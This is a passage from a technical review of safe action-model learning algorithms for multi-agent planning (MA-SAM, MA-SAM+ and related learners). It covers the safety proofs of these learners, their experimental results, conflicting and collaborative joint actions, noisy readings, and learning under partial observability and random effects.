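A small change would prevent this. If the group covers one clause about a literal, that literal is certain to be true afterwards, so the learner does not need to add it as a precondition because of any other clause. The learner should still keep the other clauses. In the abstract example, "a₁ or a₂ makes L true" follows from "a₁ makes L true", but it is the only clause showing that a₂ might also affect L, which matters for any group that contains a₂ without a₁.

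The change also matters in the building with four buttons and four windows, where MA-SAM solves only the problems with an empty goal, which make up 60% of the total. Once the records include every pair of buttons with every window, the published rule gives each pair the precondition that the window is already closed, so MA-SAM+ does no better than MA-SAM. With the change, MA-SAM+ solves the same problems as SAMoJA.

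### Why the macro-actions are safe

A macro-action has all the learned preconditions of its member actions, and these include all the members' real preconditions. Each member is therefore applicable in every state where the model permits the macro-action.

For the effects, suppose a literal is not a precondition of the macro-action, and consider any member action that might make it true. Since the literal is not a learned precondition of that action, some record shows it false just before an agent took the action. If it was still false afterwards, the action does not make it true. If it was true afterwards, some clause includes the action. The group must contain every action in this clause, because otherwise step 5 would have made the literal a precondition. At least one member therefore makes the literal true, and the macro-action lists it as an effect. So the predicted state is correct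 in both cases.

This argument assumes that the members do not contradict one another. Groups that come from a single clause meet this condition because their members occurred together in a record, but a union of groups may not. Suppose one pair of actions always turns the light on, another pair always turns it off, and MA-SAM cannot separate the actions in either pair. Their union then has both light-on and ¬light-on as effects. The published pseudocode does not check for this, so a program that uses it should discard such unions.

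### Running time

MA-SAM+ takes time

O(N_A^k · k · N_pb² · N_T)

This bound uses the same symbols as MA-SAM's. It differs only in that the number of single-agent actions, N_A, is raised to the power k, the number of agents, because of the number of possible groups.

The bound holds only if the learner discards groups with more actions than there are agents. Suppose 20 actions form ten ambiguous pairs. Step 2 then produces 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups, more than N_A^k, which is 400 for two agents. All but ten of these groups need at least four agents.

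Juba and colleagues faced the same growth with their proxy actions and suggested giving the clauses to a conformant planner instead, as EPI-SAM later did for missing observations. This approach could also replace macro-actions, but it would make planning harder.

### How Mordoch and colleagues tested the algorithms

Most of the test domains come from a 2015 competition that Štolba, Komenda and Kovacs (2016) describe in *Competition of Distributed and Multiagent Planners (CoDMAP)*. It had 12 domains with 20 problems each. Mordoch and colleagues used seven of the domains: Blocks, Depots, Driverlog, Logistics, Rovers, Satellite and Sokoban. They left out the others for technical reasons, such as action costs or plans in which only one agent acts. They report that the problems in one excluded domain, Wireless, were unsolvable. But the competition's winning planner failed on only 18 of the 240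 problems, so at least two of the 20 Wireless problems must have solutions.

They added an eighth domain based on the video game Overcooked. It uses a simulated kitchen from *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), where agents chop ingredients, put them on plates and deliver the finished dish.

In each domain, Mordoch and colleagues used 80% of the problems for training and 20% for testing, and they repeated every experiment five times with different splits. They measured coverage, the share of test problems that a planner solved with the learned model. The planner, Fast Downward, had 15 minutes per problem, and a separate program checked each plan against the real action model. They also measured applicability, the share of each action's uses in the test runs that the learned model permits, averaged over all actions.

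The baseline was SAM, restricted to steps in which a single agent acts. Mordoch and colleagues did not test SAMoJA because of its size and its inability to generalise. Its size would hardly have been a problem in these tests, since no step had more than two agents taking real actions.

The training plans came from planners that output one action at a time. Mordoch and colleagues merged as many neighbouring actions as possible into joint actions, but 76% to 98% of steps still had only one agent acting. To create more joint actions, they added one of the two dummy actions to each step with probability 0.65. These actions switch dummy-predicate on and off.

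### Results

MA-SAM+ had higher coverage than MA-SAM in all eight domains, and both did much better than SAM. Mordoch and colleagues report the largest difference between the two new algorithms in Depots, where after ten transitions MA-SAM solved none of the test problems and MA-SAM+ solved 73%. MA-SAM's applicability was already 0.53 by then, but a planner may need every action in the domain to reach a goal, so one missing action can reduce coverage to zero.

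The applicability figures cover only MA-SAM and SAM. The table gives them for the largest number of transitions reported in each domain, along with the share of single-agent steps before and after the dummy actions were added.

| Domain | Single-agent steps before | Single-agent steps after | Transitions | MA-SAM applicability | SAM applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 90% | 10% | 70 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
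| Depots | 92% | 13% | 30 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Driverlog | 95% | 10% | 80 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Logistics | 76% | 12% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Rovers | 88% | 15% | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Satellite | 98% | 34% | 70 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Sokoban | 77% | 29% | 95 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overcooked | 85% | 32% | 800 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

MA-SAM's models contain many surplus preconditions, but most do little harm. In Logistics, only 66% of the learned preconditions are real, yet the model permits 99% of the test actions. Many surplus preconditions hold whenever the real ones do. In Blocks, for example, an agent that picks up a block is never already holding it.

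Coverage sometimes fell as the learners received more data. MA-SAM's coverage dropped to zero in Blocks at 50 transitions and in Logistics at 55, then recovered. Applicability fell only slightly at the same points, from 0.68 to 0.65 in Blocks and from 0.93 to 0.86 in Logistics. One cause is that new records can make MA-SAM remove an action. This affects MA-SAM+ less because its macro-actions can replace the removed action, but its coverage in Satellite still dropped by 45% between 20 and 30 transitions. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that extra macro-actions may also slow the planner down until it runs out of time. The unnecessary preconditions may contribute as well, since they can also appear when a learner receives more records.

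In Rovers, coverage stopped improving after 350 transitions and stayed below 40% for both new algorithms, although MA-SAM's applicability reached 0.85. Almost every goal requires a rover to send data back, and the three actions for doing so have the most parameters. These actions also change the state very little, so the runs contain few different states that could help rule out unnecessary preconditions.

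### What the dummy actions do to the comparison

SAM learns only from single-agent steps, and the dummy actions turned most of these into joint steps. In Blocks, SAM could use only about 7 of the 70 transitions, but could have used about 63 without the dummy actions.

In five of the eight domains, the reduction was larger than the stated probability implies. Adding a dummy action with probability 0.65 should leave 35% of the single-agent steps unchanged, or between 27% and 34% of all steps, depending on the domain. The figures for Satellite, Sokoban and Overcooked are close to this. In the other five domains, only 10% to 15% of steps remained, which would correspond to a probability between 0.83 and 0.89.

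Mordoch and colleagues also added dummy-predicate to the goals of some randomly chosen problems. Dummy actions always accompany a real action in the records, so SAM has no example of one alone and never learns it. A planner with SAM's model therefore cannot solve any problem that requires making dummy-predicate true. SAM solved no test problems in Blocks, Satellite or Sokoban, but the added goals made some of them impossible for it by design.

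The dummy actions also affect the comparison between MA-SAM and MA-SAM+. Dummy-predicate has no parameters, so when it changes, MA-SAM's relevance condition cannot narrow down which action caused the change, though it can for most real effects. In Depots, where only one agent acted in 92% of the original steps, most of the ambiguity must have come from the dummy actions. The difference between 0% and 73% therefore mainly reflects how well the two algorithms handle an artificial fluent.

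A separate experiment in Rovers used no dummy actions and varied the number of rovers.

| Rovers | Single-agent steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | all three algorithms similar |
| 4 | 86% | MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ better than SAM |
| 8 | 80% | all three algorithms similar |
| 16 | 79% | no test problems solved |

MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ did not differ notably with any number of rovers. The rover test is the only one with unaltered steps, and it covers a single domain, so it is still unclear how often macro-actions help in practice. They should help most where a fixed routine makes agents take the same actions together, as with unlock and scan, but none of the experiments contains such a routine.

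The failure with 16 rovers probably has more to do with planning than with learning. Because the actions have parameters, there are nine to learn however many rovers there are, and 79% of the steps were simple enough even for SAM. But with 16 rovers, the planner has many more actions to choose from in every state. Mordoch and colleagues do not report how many of these problems Fast Downward solves within 15 minutes with the real action model, which would settle the question.

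## Agents whose actions conflict or work only together

MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ are safe only if the records contain well-defined joint actions, whose members neither contradict one another nor have extra effects as a group. A single record that violates this assumption can make the learned model wrong even about actions that played no part in the violation. Suppose the learner receives two records:

- First record: robot-1 uses unlock on door-7 while robot-2 pushes the same door shut. The door is closed before and afterwards.
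- Second record: robot-1 uses unlock on door-7 while robot-2 scans it. The door is closed before and open afterwards.

MA-SAM applies rule 2 to the first record and rules out opening doors as an effect of unlock, so it attributes the open door in the second record to the scan. To open a closed door, a planner using this model sends a robot to scan it, but the door stays closed.

The safety proof fails here because it requires every inference about effects to be true. If the door had ended up open in the first record, MA-SAM would have wrongly concluded that pushing a door does not shut it. A third record in which robot-1 unlocks the door alone would contradict the first and reveal the problem, but the published algorithm does not check for contradictions.

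### Contradictions, limits and group effects

When two simultaneous actions have contradictory effects, *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* requires the modeler either to forbid the combination or to specify the result, for example that the effect of a push overrides that of the other action.

Comparing literals does not reveal every contradiction. *Representing and Planning with Interacting Actions and Privacy* (Shekhar and Brafman, 2018) gives the example of two agents who sail the same boat to different destinations at once. Logic alone does not rule out the boat being in both places, so a person has to declare the conflict. Lifted actions make such conflicts harder to detect. If actions had no parameters, a learner would keep "the boat is not at the second destination" as a precondition of sailing to the first, and the planner would detect that the other agent's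 action violates it. A lifted action can mention only its own parameters, which do not include the second destination, so it has no such precondition.

Requiring joint actions to be well-defined also excludes some useful ones. When two agents push a box together, each changes the location that the other's action requires. Shekhar and Brafman also describe a building that locks as soon as it detects an agent entering. Two agents can both get in only by entering at the same moment, but each agent's entry makes the other's precondition false.

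Other restrictions, which Crosby and colleagues call concurrency constraints, set a lower and an upper limit on how many agents can use each set of objects at once. A joint action is allowed only if the number of agents using each set is zero or within the limits. In their maze, one agent at a time can go through a door, any number can cross a bridge together, and a boat needs at least two rowers.

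A group of agents can achieve things that its members cannot achieve separately. Shekhar and Brafman call a combination of actions a collaborative action if its effect differs from the combined effects of the individual actions. For example, two robots that lift opposite ends of a table together keep it level, while one robot lifting alone tips everything on the table onto the floor.

MA-SAM learns a dangerous model of the table. Suppose two robots always lift the table together, and a vase on it stays in place each time. By rule 2, MA-SAM infers that lifting one end does not make the vase fall. The model therefore permits one robot to lift its end alone, which makes the vase fall and break.

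### Why only recorded combinations are safe

If actions can interact in any way, each combination may have its own preconditions and effects. Even if the records include robots 1 and 2 acting together and robots 2 and 3 acting together, something might still break when all three act together or when robot 1 acts alone, so a safe learner can permit neither.

SAMoJA can still permit the recorded combinations of actions. It remains safe because it does not rely on assumptions about what each action in a joint action would do on its own.

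Mordoch and colleagues suggest several restrictions under which a learner could generalise further, but they give no pseudocode, proofs or experiments for them. They leave conflicting and collaborative actions to future work.

### Conflicts among at most n actions

Suppose actions keep their individual effects, but some combinations are forbidden. If every conflict arises among at most n actions, the learner needs to see only combinations of up to n actions. For example, with n = 2, if the learner has seen robots 1 and 2, robots 1 and 3, and robots 2 and 3 acting together, it can permit all three actions at once, because any conflict among them would involve one of these pairs, and each pair has already worked.

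The table shows how many combinations of two or more actions the learner has to check for ten agents with ten actions each.

| Largest possible conflict (n) | Groups of agents | Combinations of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 165 | 124,500 |
| 4 | 375 | 2,224,500 |
| 10 (all group sizes) | 1,013 | about 26 billion |

The learner may need fewer records than there are combinations of actions. If all ten agents act at once without a conflict, the learner can rule out conflicts in 45 pairs of actions from that one record, so it needs at least 100 records to cover 4,500 pairs. In ordinary benchmark runs, at most two agents act at once, so each record can rule out a conflict in at most one pair.

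Lifting also reduces the number of pairs to consider. If all ten agents have the same ten lifted actions, there are only 55 pairs of action types. The learner must still distinguish pairs that use the same object from pairs that do not, because two robots can go through different doors at once but may collide in the same one.

The engineer has to know n in advance, because it cannot be learned from the records. Suppose a footbridge carries two robots but collapses under three. Each pair of three robots has crossed safely, and the engineer has set n to 2. The planner then sends all three across together, and the bridge collapses. With the correct value of 3, the learner would have required a record of three robots crossing together. Setting n too high keeps the model safe but requires more data. In the table, choosing 3 instead of 2 multiplies the number of combinations by almost 28.

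### Learning limits from counts

A learner could also estimate the limits used by Crosby and colleagues. It counts how many actions use the same objects in each recorded joint action and keeps the lowest and highest counts. If the records show two robots rowing a boat at one time and eight rowing it at another, the learner permits any number from two to eight.

This is safe if the real rule is a single range, because the learned range then lies within it. It also needs very little data. With ten interchangeable robots, the two records are enough to permit all 1,002 groups of two to eight. The learner needs to know that the permitted numbers have no gaps, but it does not need a value of n. If the boat capsizes with an odd number of rowers, the same two records lead to a plan with three rowers that fails.

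Someone must also specify which objects and actions to count together. Crosby and colleagues apply the limit for rowing to each combination of boat and starting location. If the limit applied to the boat alone, two agents could meet the minimum while rowing in opposite directions.

They also describe a case that their limits cannot express. Several agents can paint a door at once, but only one can walk through it at a time. If a learner counts both activities together and has seen two robots painting the same door, it sets the upper limit to two, and the planner sends two robots through the doorway at once. Separate limits for painting and walking would prevent this but still allow one robot to walk through while another paints, even if no record contains that combination.

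### Inferring contradictions

Mordoch and colleagues propose comparing the learned actions to find contradictory preconditions or effects. The learner fills in each action's parameters with objects from the records and checks which pairs of actions contradict each other. The planner can then skip those pairs, which also reduces the number of combinations to search.

This works only if the learned effects are correct. In the closed-door example, MA-SAM wrongly rules out opening the door as an effect of unlocking it before it compares the actions. The comparison therefore finds no contradiction between unlocking a door and pushing it shut, and does not correct the mistake.

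A stricter version of rule 2 would prevent this. The learner would rule out an effect only when exactly one action in the record is relevant to that literal, because then no other action could have cancelled the effect. In the first record, unlocking and pushing are both relevant to whether door-7 is open, so the learner would draw no conclusion about either. Rule 3 needs no change, because if a door was closed and is now open, one of the actions must have opened it. The stricter rule would slow learning, particularly about facts without parameters, such as whether the light is on.

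This change does not help with collaborative actions. If the two ends of the table count as different objects, only one lift is relevant to each end, but the result still depends on both lifts.

### Learning what a group can do

Collaborative actions are easiest to learn if the records label them, because the learner does not have to work out which agents acted together. If a record lists "robots 1 and 2 push the box together" as one action, MA-SAM+ can treat it as another macro-action with both robots as parameters.

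When labels are unavailable, Mordoch and colleagues suggest treating a collaborative effect as a conditional effect of the joint action, with the condition that the members act on the same object. For example, when two robots each push a heavy box, a box moves only if both push the same one. The learner would use MA-SAM+ for joint actions of up to n members and learn their conditional effects with the method from *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*.

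That method, Conditional-SAM, keeps a list of possible conditions for each effect. It removes a condition if the condition held but the effect's literal was false afterwards, or if the literal became true when the condition did not hold. Suppose two robots push the same heavy box with the light on, and the box moves. The effect might depend on the shared box, on the light or on neither, so the model permits this joint action only when the robots push the same box and the light is on. In a second record, the robots push different heavy boxes with the light on and neither box moves, which leaves the shared box as the only possible explanation.

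Conditional-SAM must be given the maximum number of literals in a condition and the maximum size of a group. It also assumes that each effect of an action has only one possible condition, and box pushing can violate this. In Shekhar and Brafman's example, one agent can move a light box, but a heavy box takes two. So when two agents push at once, a box moves if it is light or if both push it.

Suppose a third record shows two robots moving the same light box. The shared box still explains all three records, and the weight of the box is no longer a precondition. The learned model now predicts that two light boxes will stay in place if each robot pushes a different one, when in fact both boxes move.

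An n that is too small is just as dangerous here. Suppose two robots pushing a crate move it one metre, but three move it two metres. With n = 2, the learner treats three simultaneous pushes as a pair and a single push, and predicts a move of one metre. If the crate is one metre from the edge of a loading dock, a plan that uses all three robots pushes it over the edge. Shekhar and Brafman leave it to the person writing the model to add a separate action for three agents or limit how many can push.

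Records of large groups are also less informative about cooperation than about conflicts. If ten robots cross a bridge safely, each pair can cross it too, but if ten robots lift a table, the learner cannot tell from the record what any two of them can do. It needs separate records of smaller groups acting on the table without the others. For ten agents with ten actions each and n = 2, the learner must check 100 single actions as well as the 4,500 pairs.

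### Planners and test domains

Mordoch and colleagues did not test any of these ideas, because they built their training runs only from well-defined joint actions. But suitable planners and test problems already exist. Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson developed the first planner for effects that depend on what other agents do. In *Solving Concurrent Multiagent Planning using Classical Planning*, they tested versions of their method on four domains that require simultaneous actions, including table moving and box pushing. Two versions limited joint actions to two or four members, much as n limits what a learner has to consider.

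Problems in which agents' actions conflict or work only together can be slow to solve, even with a correct model. Shekhar and Brafman translated their problems into single-agent ones and gave them to Fast Downward, the planner that Mordoch and colleagues also used. A table-moving problem with five agents and eight rooms took 46 minutes to solve, three times as long as Mordoch and colleagues allowed for each test problem.

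## Wrong readings and combinations of missing facts, chance and concurrency

Every safety proof so far assumes that the recorded values are correct. PI-SAM and EPI-SAM can handle a camera that does not show the door, but not one that shows an open door as closed.

### What a single wrong reading does

Suppose a robot unlocks a door with the key in its hand, but a sensor error makes the record show holding-key as false just before the action and true just after it. Rule 1 makes SAM delete holding-key from the preconditions of unlock, and rule 3 makes SAM add it to the effects. A planner using this model would send a robot without a key to unlock a door, and might use unlock as a way to obtain a key.

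SAM never restores a precondition, so a single wrong reading can remove a real one permanently. If each reading of at-door and holding-key, the two real preconditions of unlock, is independently wrong with probability 0.001, then holding-key remains after 1,000 uses of unlock with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability that both remain is about 0.14. More data makes the model less safe, since after 10,000 uses the chance that holding-key remains is only about 1 in 22,000.

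Errors can also make EPI-SAM's clauses contradict one another. The conformant planning problem then has no possible starting state, so any sequence of actions trivially counts as a valid plan. A program based on EPI-SAM should check the clauses for contradictions before planning.

A learner that knows the error rate could wait for more evidence before deleting a literal. At a rate of 0.001, a real precondition appears false about once in 1,000 uses, and the probability that it appears false seven or more times is below 1 in 10,000. The learner could therefore require at least seven false readings in 1,000 uses. With a similar rule for effects, the model would be safe with high probability if the errors are independent. If a camera misreads the door every time the light is off, the errors are not independent and would exceed any such threshold.

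### Learners that tolerate errors

Several learners accept wrong readings, but none of those described here has a safety guarantee. *Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces* (Lamanna and Serafini, 2024) presents NOLAM, which calculates the probability, given the records, that a literal is a precondition or an effect of an action. It then outputs the most probable model or draws one at random according to these probabilities. The paper reports that NOLAM's models are more accurate than those of earlier methods and much better for solving new problems. In AMLGym, a software package for comparing learners, the user has to give NOLAM the error rate.

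The most probable model can leave out a literal that has a 40% chance of being a precondition, but a safe learner would have to keep it.

*Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) compared SAM and NOLAM with OffLAM, a method by Lamanna and colleagues for incomplete records, and ROSAME, a neural network designed for noisy ones. Each learner received ten trajectories in each of 20 competition domains, and a planner then used the learned models on up to ten new problems per domain. The table gives averages over the domains. A false plan is one that cannot be carried out or misses the goal.

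| Learner | Problems solved | Problems with a false plan |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 80% | 0% |
| NOLAM | 75% | 5% |
| OffLAM | 90% | 10% |
| ROSAME | 54% | 17% |

The records in this comparison contained no errors, so it does not test how well NOLAM and ROSAME handle noise. Stern and colleagues also did not tune ROSAME's settings. The comparison does show that a safety guarantee can matter even with perfect records. OffLAM solved every problem in 18 domains, but all its plans in the other two were false. In one of these, Goldminer, OffLAM missed an effect that no record revealed. SAM missed it too, but kept the corresponding literal as a precondition, so its plans worked.

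Learning from images adds another source of error, because a neural network must first identify which facts each image shows. NeSyAM, the image-based learner by Kikaj and colleagues, predicts for each action and fact whether the action requires the fact, makes it true, makes it false or does not involve it. When no part of the images was covered, it identified all 90 real preconditions and effects, but it also wrongly labelled about 73 of the 101 uninvolved facts as preconditions or effects.

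Kikaj and colleagues explain that if a fact is true before and after every use of an action, the records cannot show whether the action requires it. SAM always treats such a fact as a precondition, while NeSyAM assigns it the role with the higher estimated probability. NeSyAM's method does not rule out false effects or missing preconditions.

Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, let the robot choose its own actions while it learns. Their algorithm, OHCAM, can learn effects that depend on the state and effects on objects that are not among the action's parameters. For example, wiping a plate can knock over a can standing on it. OHCAM keeps several hypotheses about when each effect occurs and picks actions whose results they disagree about. It scores a hypothesis with a condition of |C|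 literals as

|C| · log α + (number of wrong predictions) · log ε

Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1. This ε is unrelated to the ε of approximate completeness. Each wrong prediction lowers a hypothesis's score but does not eliminate the hypothesis, so OHCAM can recover from a sensor error. OHCAM begins with the simplest hypotheses and adds literals to their conditions only when the data justify it.

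After 100 actions, OHCAM's models solved between 96% and 100% of test tasks in five of six domains, and 70% in the sixth. Conditional-SAM, which learned from demonstrations, ranged from 100% in one domain to 0% in another, because it needed more data to rule out unnecessary conditions. Jewett and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm, in which about 5% of readings or movements went wrong. After 250 actions, OHCAM's models solved all 15 test tasks. Conditional-SAM's model produced no plans for stacking magnetic blocks, one of the two types of task.

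Jewett and colleagues prove that OHCAM's search finds the highest-scoring hypothesis, but not that the resulting plans work. Shorter conditions also score higher, whereas SAM starts with the longest possible list. If every recorded use of an action succeeded, the highest-scoring hypothesis would be that the action has no preconditions. The robot must therefore fail at an action to learn what the action requires, and safe learning is meant to avoid such failures.

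Noise can cause even an accurate learner to produce unsafe models. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) trained a neural network, DIAS, on records that name each action but not the objects involved. With an average of one wrong value per transition, 27 of 70 learned models behaved exactly like the real ones in tests. In the Logistics and Spanner domains, every model permitted all the results that were really possible and some that were not. Reiter and colleagues suspect that DIAS dropped preconditions because the wrong values made them look violated. More training data helped in only one of the five domains they checked.

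Without a safety requirement, a single learner can handle many imperfections in its data at once. *Learning Action Models from Disordered and Noisy Plan Traces* (Zhuo, Peng and Kambhampati, 2019) presents a method that learns from records with missing and wrong values, simultaneous actions and actions in the wrong order. The method turns the records into weighted constraints and uses a MAX-SAT solver to satisfy as many as possible, favouring those with more weight. The chosen model may contradict some of the records, so the method cannot provide SAM's safety guarantee.

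### Missing facts and random effects

In 2021, Juba and colleagues named partial observability and random effects as the next steps for safe learning. Later work addressed them separately, and no published safe learner appears to handle both.

A gap in the records can depend on the outcome. Suppose unlock works 80% of the time and the door is always visible beforehand. When the door opens, light from the next room helps the camera, so the record shows the result 90% of the time. When the lock jams, it shows the result only 30% of the time. Out of 100 uses, about 72 appear as successes, 6 as jams and 22 without a result. The success rate among the visible results is 72/78, or about 0.92, compared with the true rate of 0.8.

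The table shows the probability intervals that SAM+ would typically compute from the visible results, with the same risk of error as in the earlier robot example.

| Uses of unlock | Visible results | Interval for the success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 780 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 7,800 | 0.90 to 0.94 |

From about 270 uses, the interval excludes the true value of 0.8, and more data only narrows it around the wrong value. A planner whose task requires 90% reliability would eventually accept a single attempt at the door, even though such an attempt fails one time in five.

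The records still satisfy bounded concealment, the assumption behind PI-SAM's data bound, because the door is visible both before and after 78% of uses. Bounded concealment is enough when effects are deterministic, since one visible success shows that unlock opens the door. Estimating a probability also requires that successes and failures are equally visible, or that the size of the difference in their visibility is known.

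A learner can stay safe by allowing for every possible result in the 22 uses without one. If they were all jams, the success rate would be 0.72, and if they were all successes, it would be 0.94. This range contains the true value, but more data does not narrow it. A stronger version of bounded concealment would help. If the engineer knows that both successes and jams are visible at least 30% of the time, the 6 visible jams can represent at most 20 real ones. The success rate is then at least 0.8. (These figures leave out sampling error, for which the learner would have to widen the range.)

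Missing observations can also hide which effects occur together. Suppose unlock opens the door in 80% of uses and leaves the key in the lock in 80%, but each record shows either the door or the robot's hand, not both. The two effects could occur together in anywhere from 60% to 80% of uses. A plan that needs the door open and the key still in hand could therefore have a success probability anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and more records of this kind would not narrow that range.

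### What a learner can discover about hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model for planning with both hidden facts and chance. The agent does not see the state. After each action it receives an observation, whose probability depends on the hidden state. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, examine how much of such a model an agent can learn if it initially knows only the possible actions and observations. The agent collects data by acting at random, and the method then has three steps:

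1. Estimate how likely each sequence of future observations is after each sequence of past ones, given the actions taken, and arrange these probabilities in a matrix. Under the paper's assumptions, the rank of this matrix equals the number of hidden states.
2. Factorise the matrix. For each action a and observation o, this gives a matrix M^(ao) = P · O^(ao) · T^a · P⁻¹. Here T^a contains the probabilities of moving between states, O^(ao) contains the probability of observing o in each state, and P is an unknown invertible matrix. These matrices are enough to predict observations, but not to describe the individual states.
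3. Find P with the help of actions whose matrix T^a is invertible. Adding up M^(ao) over all observations gives M^a = P · T^a · P⁻¹, so M^(ao) · (M^a)⁻¹ = P · O^(ao) · P⁻¹. The eigenvalues of this product are the probabilities of observing o in each state, and its eigenvectors provide the columns of P.

Randomness can help with the last step. If unlock always worked, the door would end up open whether it started open or closed, so T^a would not be invertible. If the lock sometimes jams, a closed door may stay closed, so the result still depends on the starting state and T^a is invertible.

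The eigenvectors are ambiguous if two states have the same observation probabilities under every invertible action. The method then learns how the system moves between groups of states that look alike, but not what happens within a group. If every two states look different under at least one invertible action, the method recovers the whole model. This theorem assumes unlimited data.

Shaw and colleagues prove that the ambiguity cannot always be removed. They construct two POMDPs with different transition probabilities that produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does. Each has three hidden states, two of which look alike. From one of these two, the action "float" leads to the third state with probability 0.5 in one POMDP and 0.475 in the other. The probability of moving between the two look-alike states also differs slightly, which offsets the effect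 on the observations.

An agent whose goals concern only observations can plan equally well with either model. But if one of the similar states is dangerous, the agent cannot calculate how often it will enter that state. Accurate predictions also don't prove that the hidden part of a model is right. In experiments by Shaw and colleagues, expectation-maximisation, a standard method, learned models that predicted observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities.

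Their method is not a safe learner either, because the agent acts at random while collecting data. In reinforcement learning, a program called a shield can stop such an agent from taking dangerous actions even when some facts are hidden. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), the shield needs a partial model of the environment in advance, and the agent may still violate the safety requirement if that model has the wrong structure. A safe action model learner must learn this structure from the records.

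### Random effects and several agents

When two robots act at once and effects are random, even complete records may not show how well each robot works alone. As an illustration, suppose two robots always try to open the same door together, and it opens 75% of the time. If they succeed independently with probabilities p and q, then

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75

Success rates of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy this equation, as do 0.75 and 0 in either order. More records of the pair only make the 0.75 estimate more precise. If one robot breaks down, a safe planner cannot count on the other, whose success rate alone might be 0. A learner can still treat the pair as one action, as SAMoJA does, and use SAM+ to estimate its success rate.

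A learner can find each robot's failure rate without any robot acting alone if the robots change partners. Suppose three robots try the door in all three possible pairs. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the probabilities that each robot fails on its own. The records give the products f₁f₂, f₁f₃ and f₂f₃, and multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives f₁². If every pair fails 25% of the time, each robot on its own fails half the time.

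This calculation is reliable only if the robots succeed or fail independently. If the door is too heavy for one robot to open, every pair might also succeed 75% of the time. The calculation would still give each robot a success rate of 0.5 alone, when the true rate is 0.

Random effects also weaken MA-SAM's method of separating actions. In the earlier example, the clause "unlock or scan opens the door" became "unlock opens the door" after one record in which a robot scanned a door and it stayed closed. With random effects, the scan might have failed by chance, so that record doesn't rule out that scanning can open the door. After 100 scans without success, SAM+'s formula gives an upper limit of 0.058 on the probability that a scan opens the door. If unlock and scan together open it 80% of the time, and their effects are independent, then unlock alone works at least 79% of the time, again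 ignoring the sampling error in the 80%. The learner can therefore replace the clause with limits on probabilities, but it needs many records to do so, while MA-SAM needed only one.

### Missing facts and several agents

Missing facts and simultaneous actions are easier to combine if effects are deterministic. EPI-SAM's clauses cover several steps and MA-SAM's cover several agents, so the combined clauses cover both.

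As an illustration, suppose the record shows door-7 closed at the start and open after two steps, but not in between:

- Step 1: robot-1 uses unlock on door-7 while robot-2 scans it.
- Step 2: robot-1 presses the light switch while robot-2 photographs door-7.

Pressing the switch does not involve the door, so MA-SAM's relevance condition excludes it as a cause. The remaining three actions give the clause

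IsEff(open, unlock) ∨ IsEff(open, scan) ∨ IsEff(open, photograph)

The door was open at the end, so photographing it does not close it. And if unlock or scan closes doors, then photographing must have opened this one:

- ¬IsEff(¬open, photograph)
- ¬IsEff(¬open, unlock) ∨ IsEff(open, photograph)
- ¬IsEff(¬open, scan) ∨ IsEff(open, photograph)

These clauses are true of the real actions as long as the joint actions are well-defined. If a later record shows a door closed just after a robot photographed it, the learner can remove photographing from the first clause, and a similar record for scanning would leave only unlocking. However, the clauses can become long. If four robots act in each of five steps and all their actions involve the door, the first clause can contain up to 20 actions, and the learner may have to rule out 19 of them.

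A simpler combination would apply MA-SAM's rules to a fluent only when its value is recorded both before and after the step, as PI-SAM does. Every conclusion about preconditions and effects would still be true, and MA-SAM's test for safe application would still work, so the learned model would be safe regardless of which values are missing.

Neither paper proves this, because Le and colleagues assume one action per step and Mordoch and colleagues assume complete records. The combined learner would also have the weaknesses of both algorithms. A fluent that the records never show would block every action to which it is relevant, and two actions that always occur together could remain unusable even if the records show everything else.
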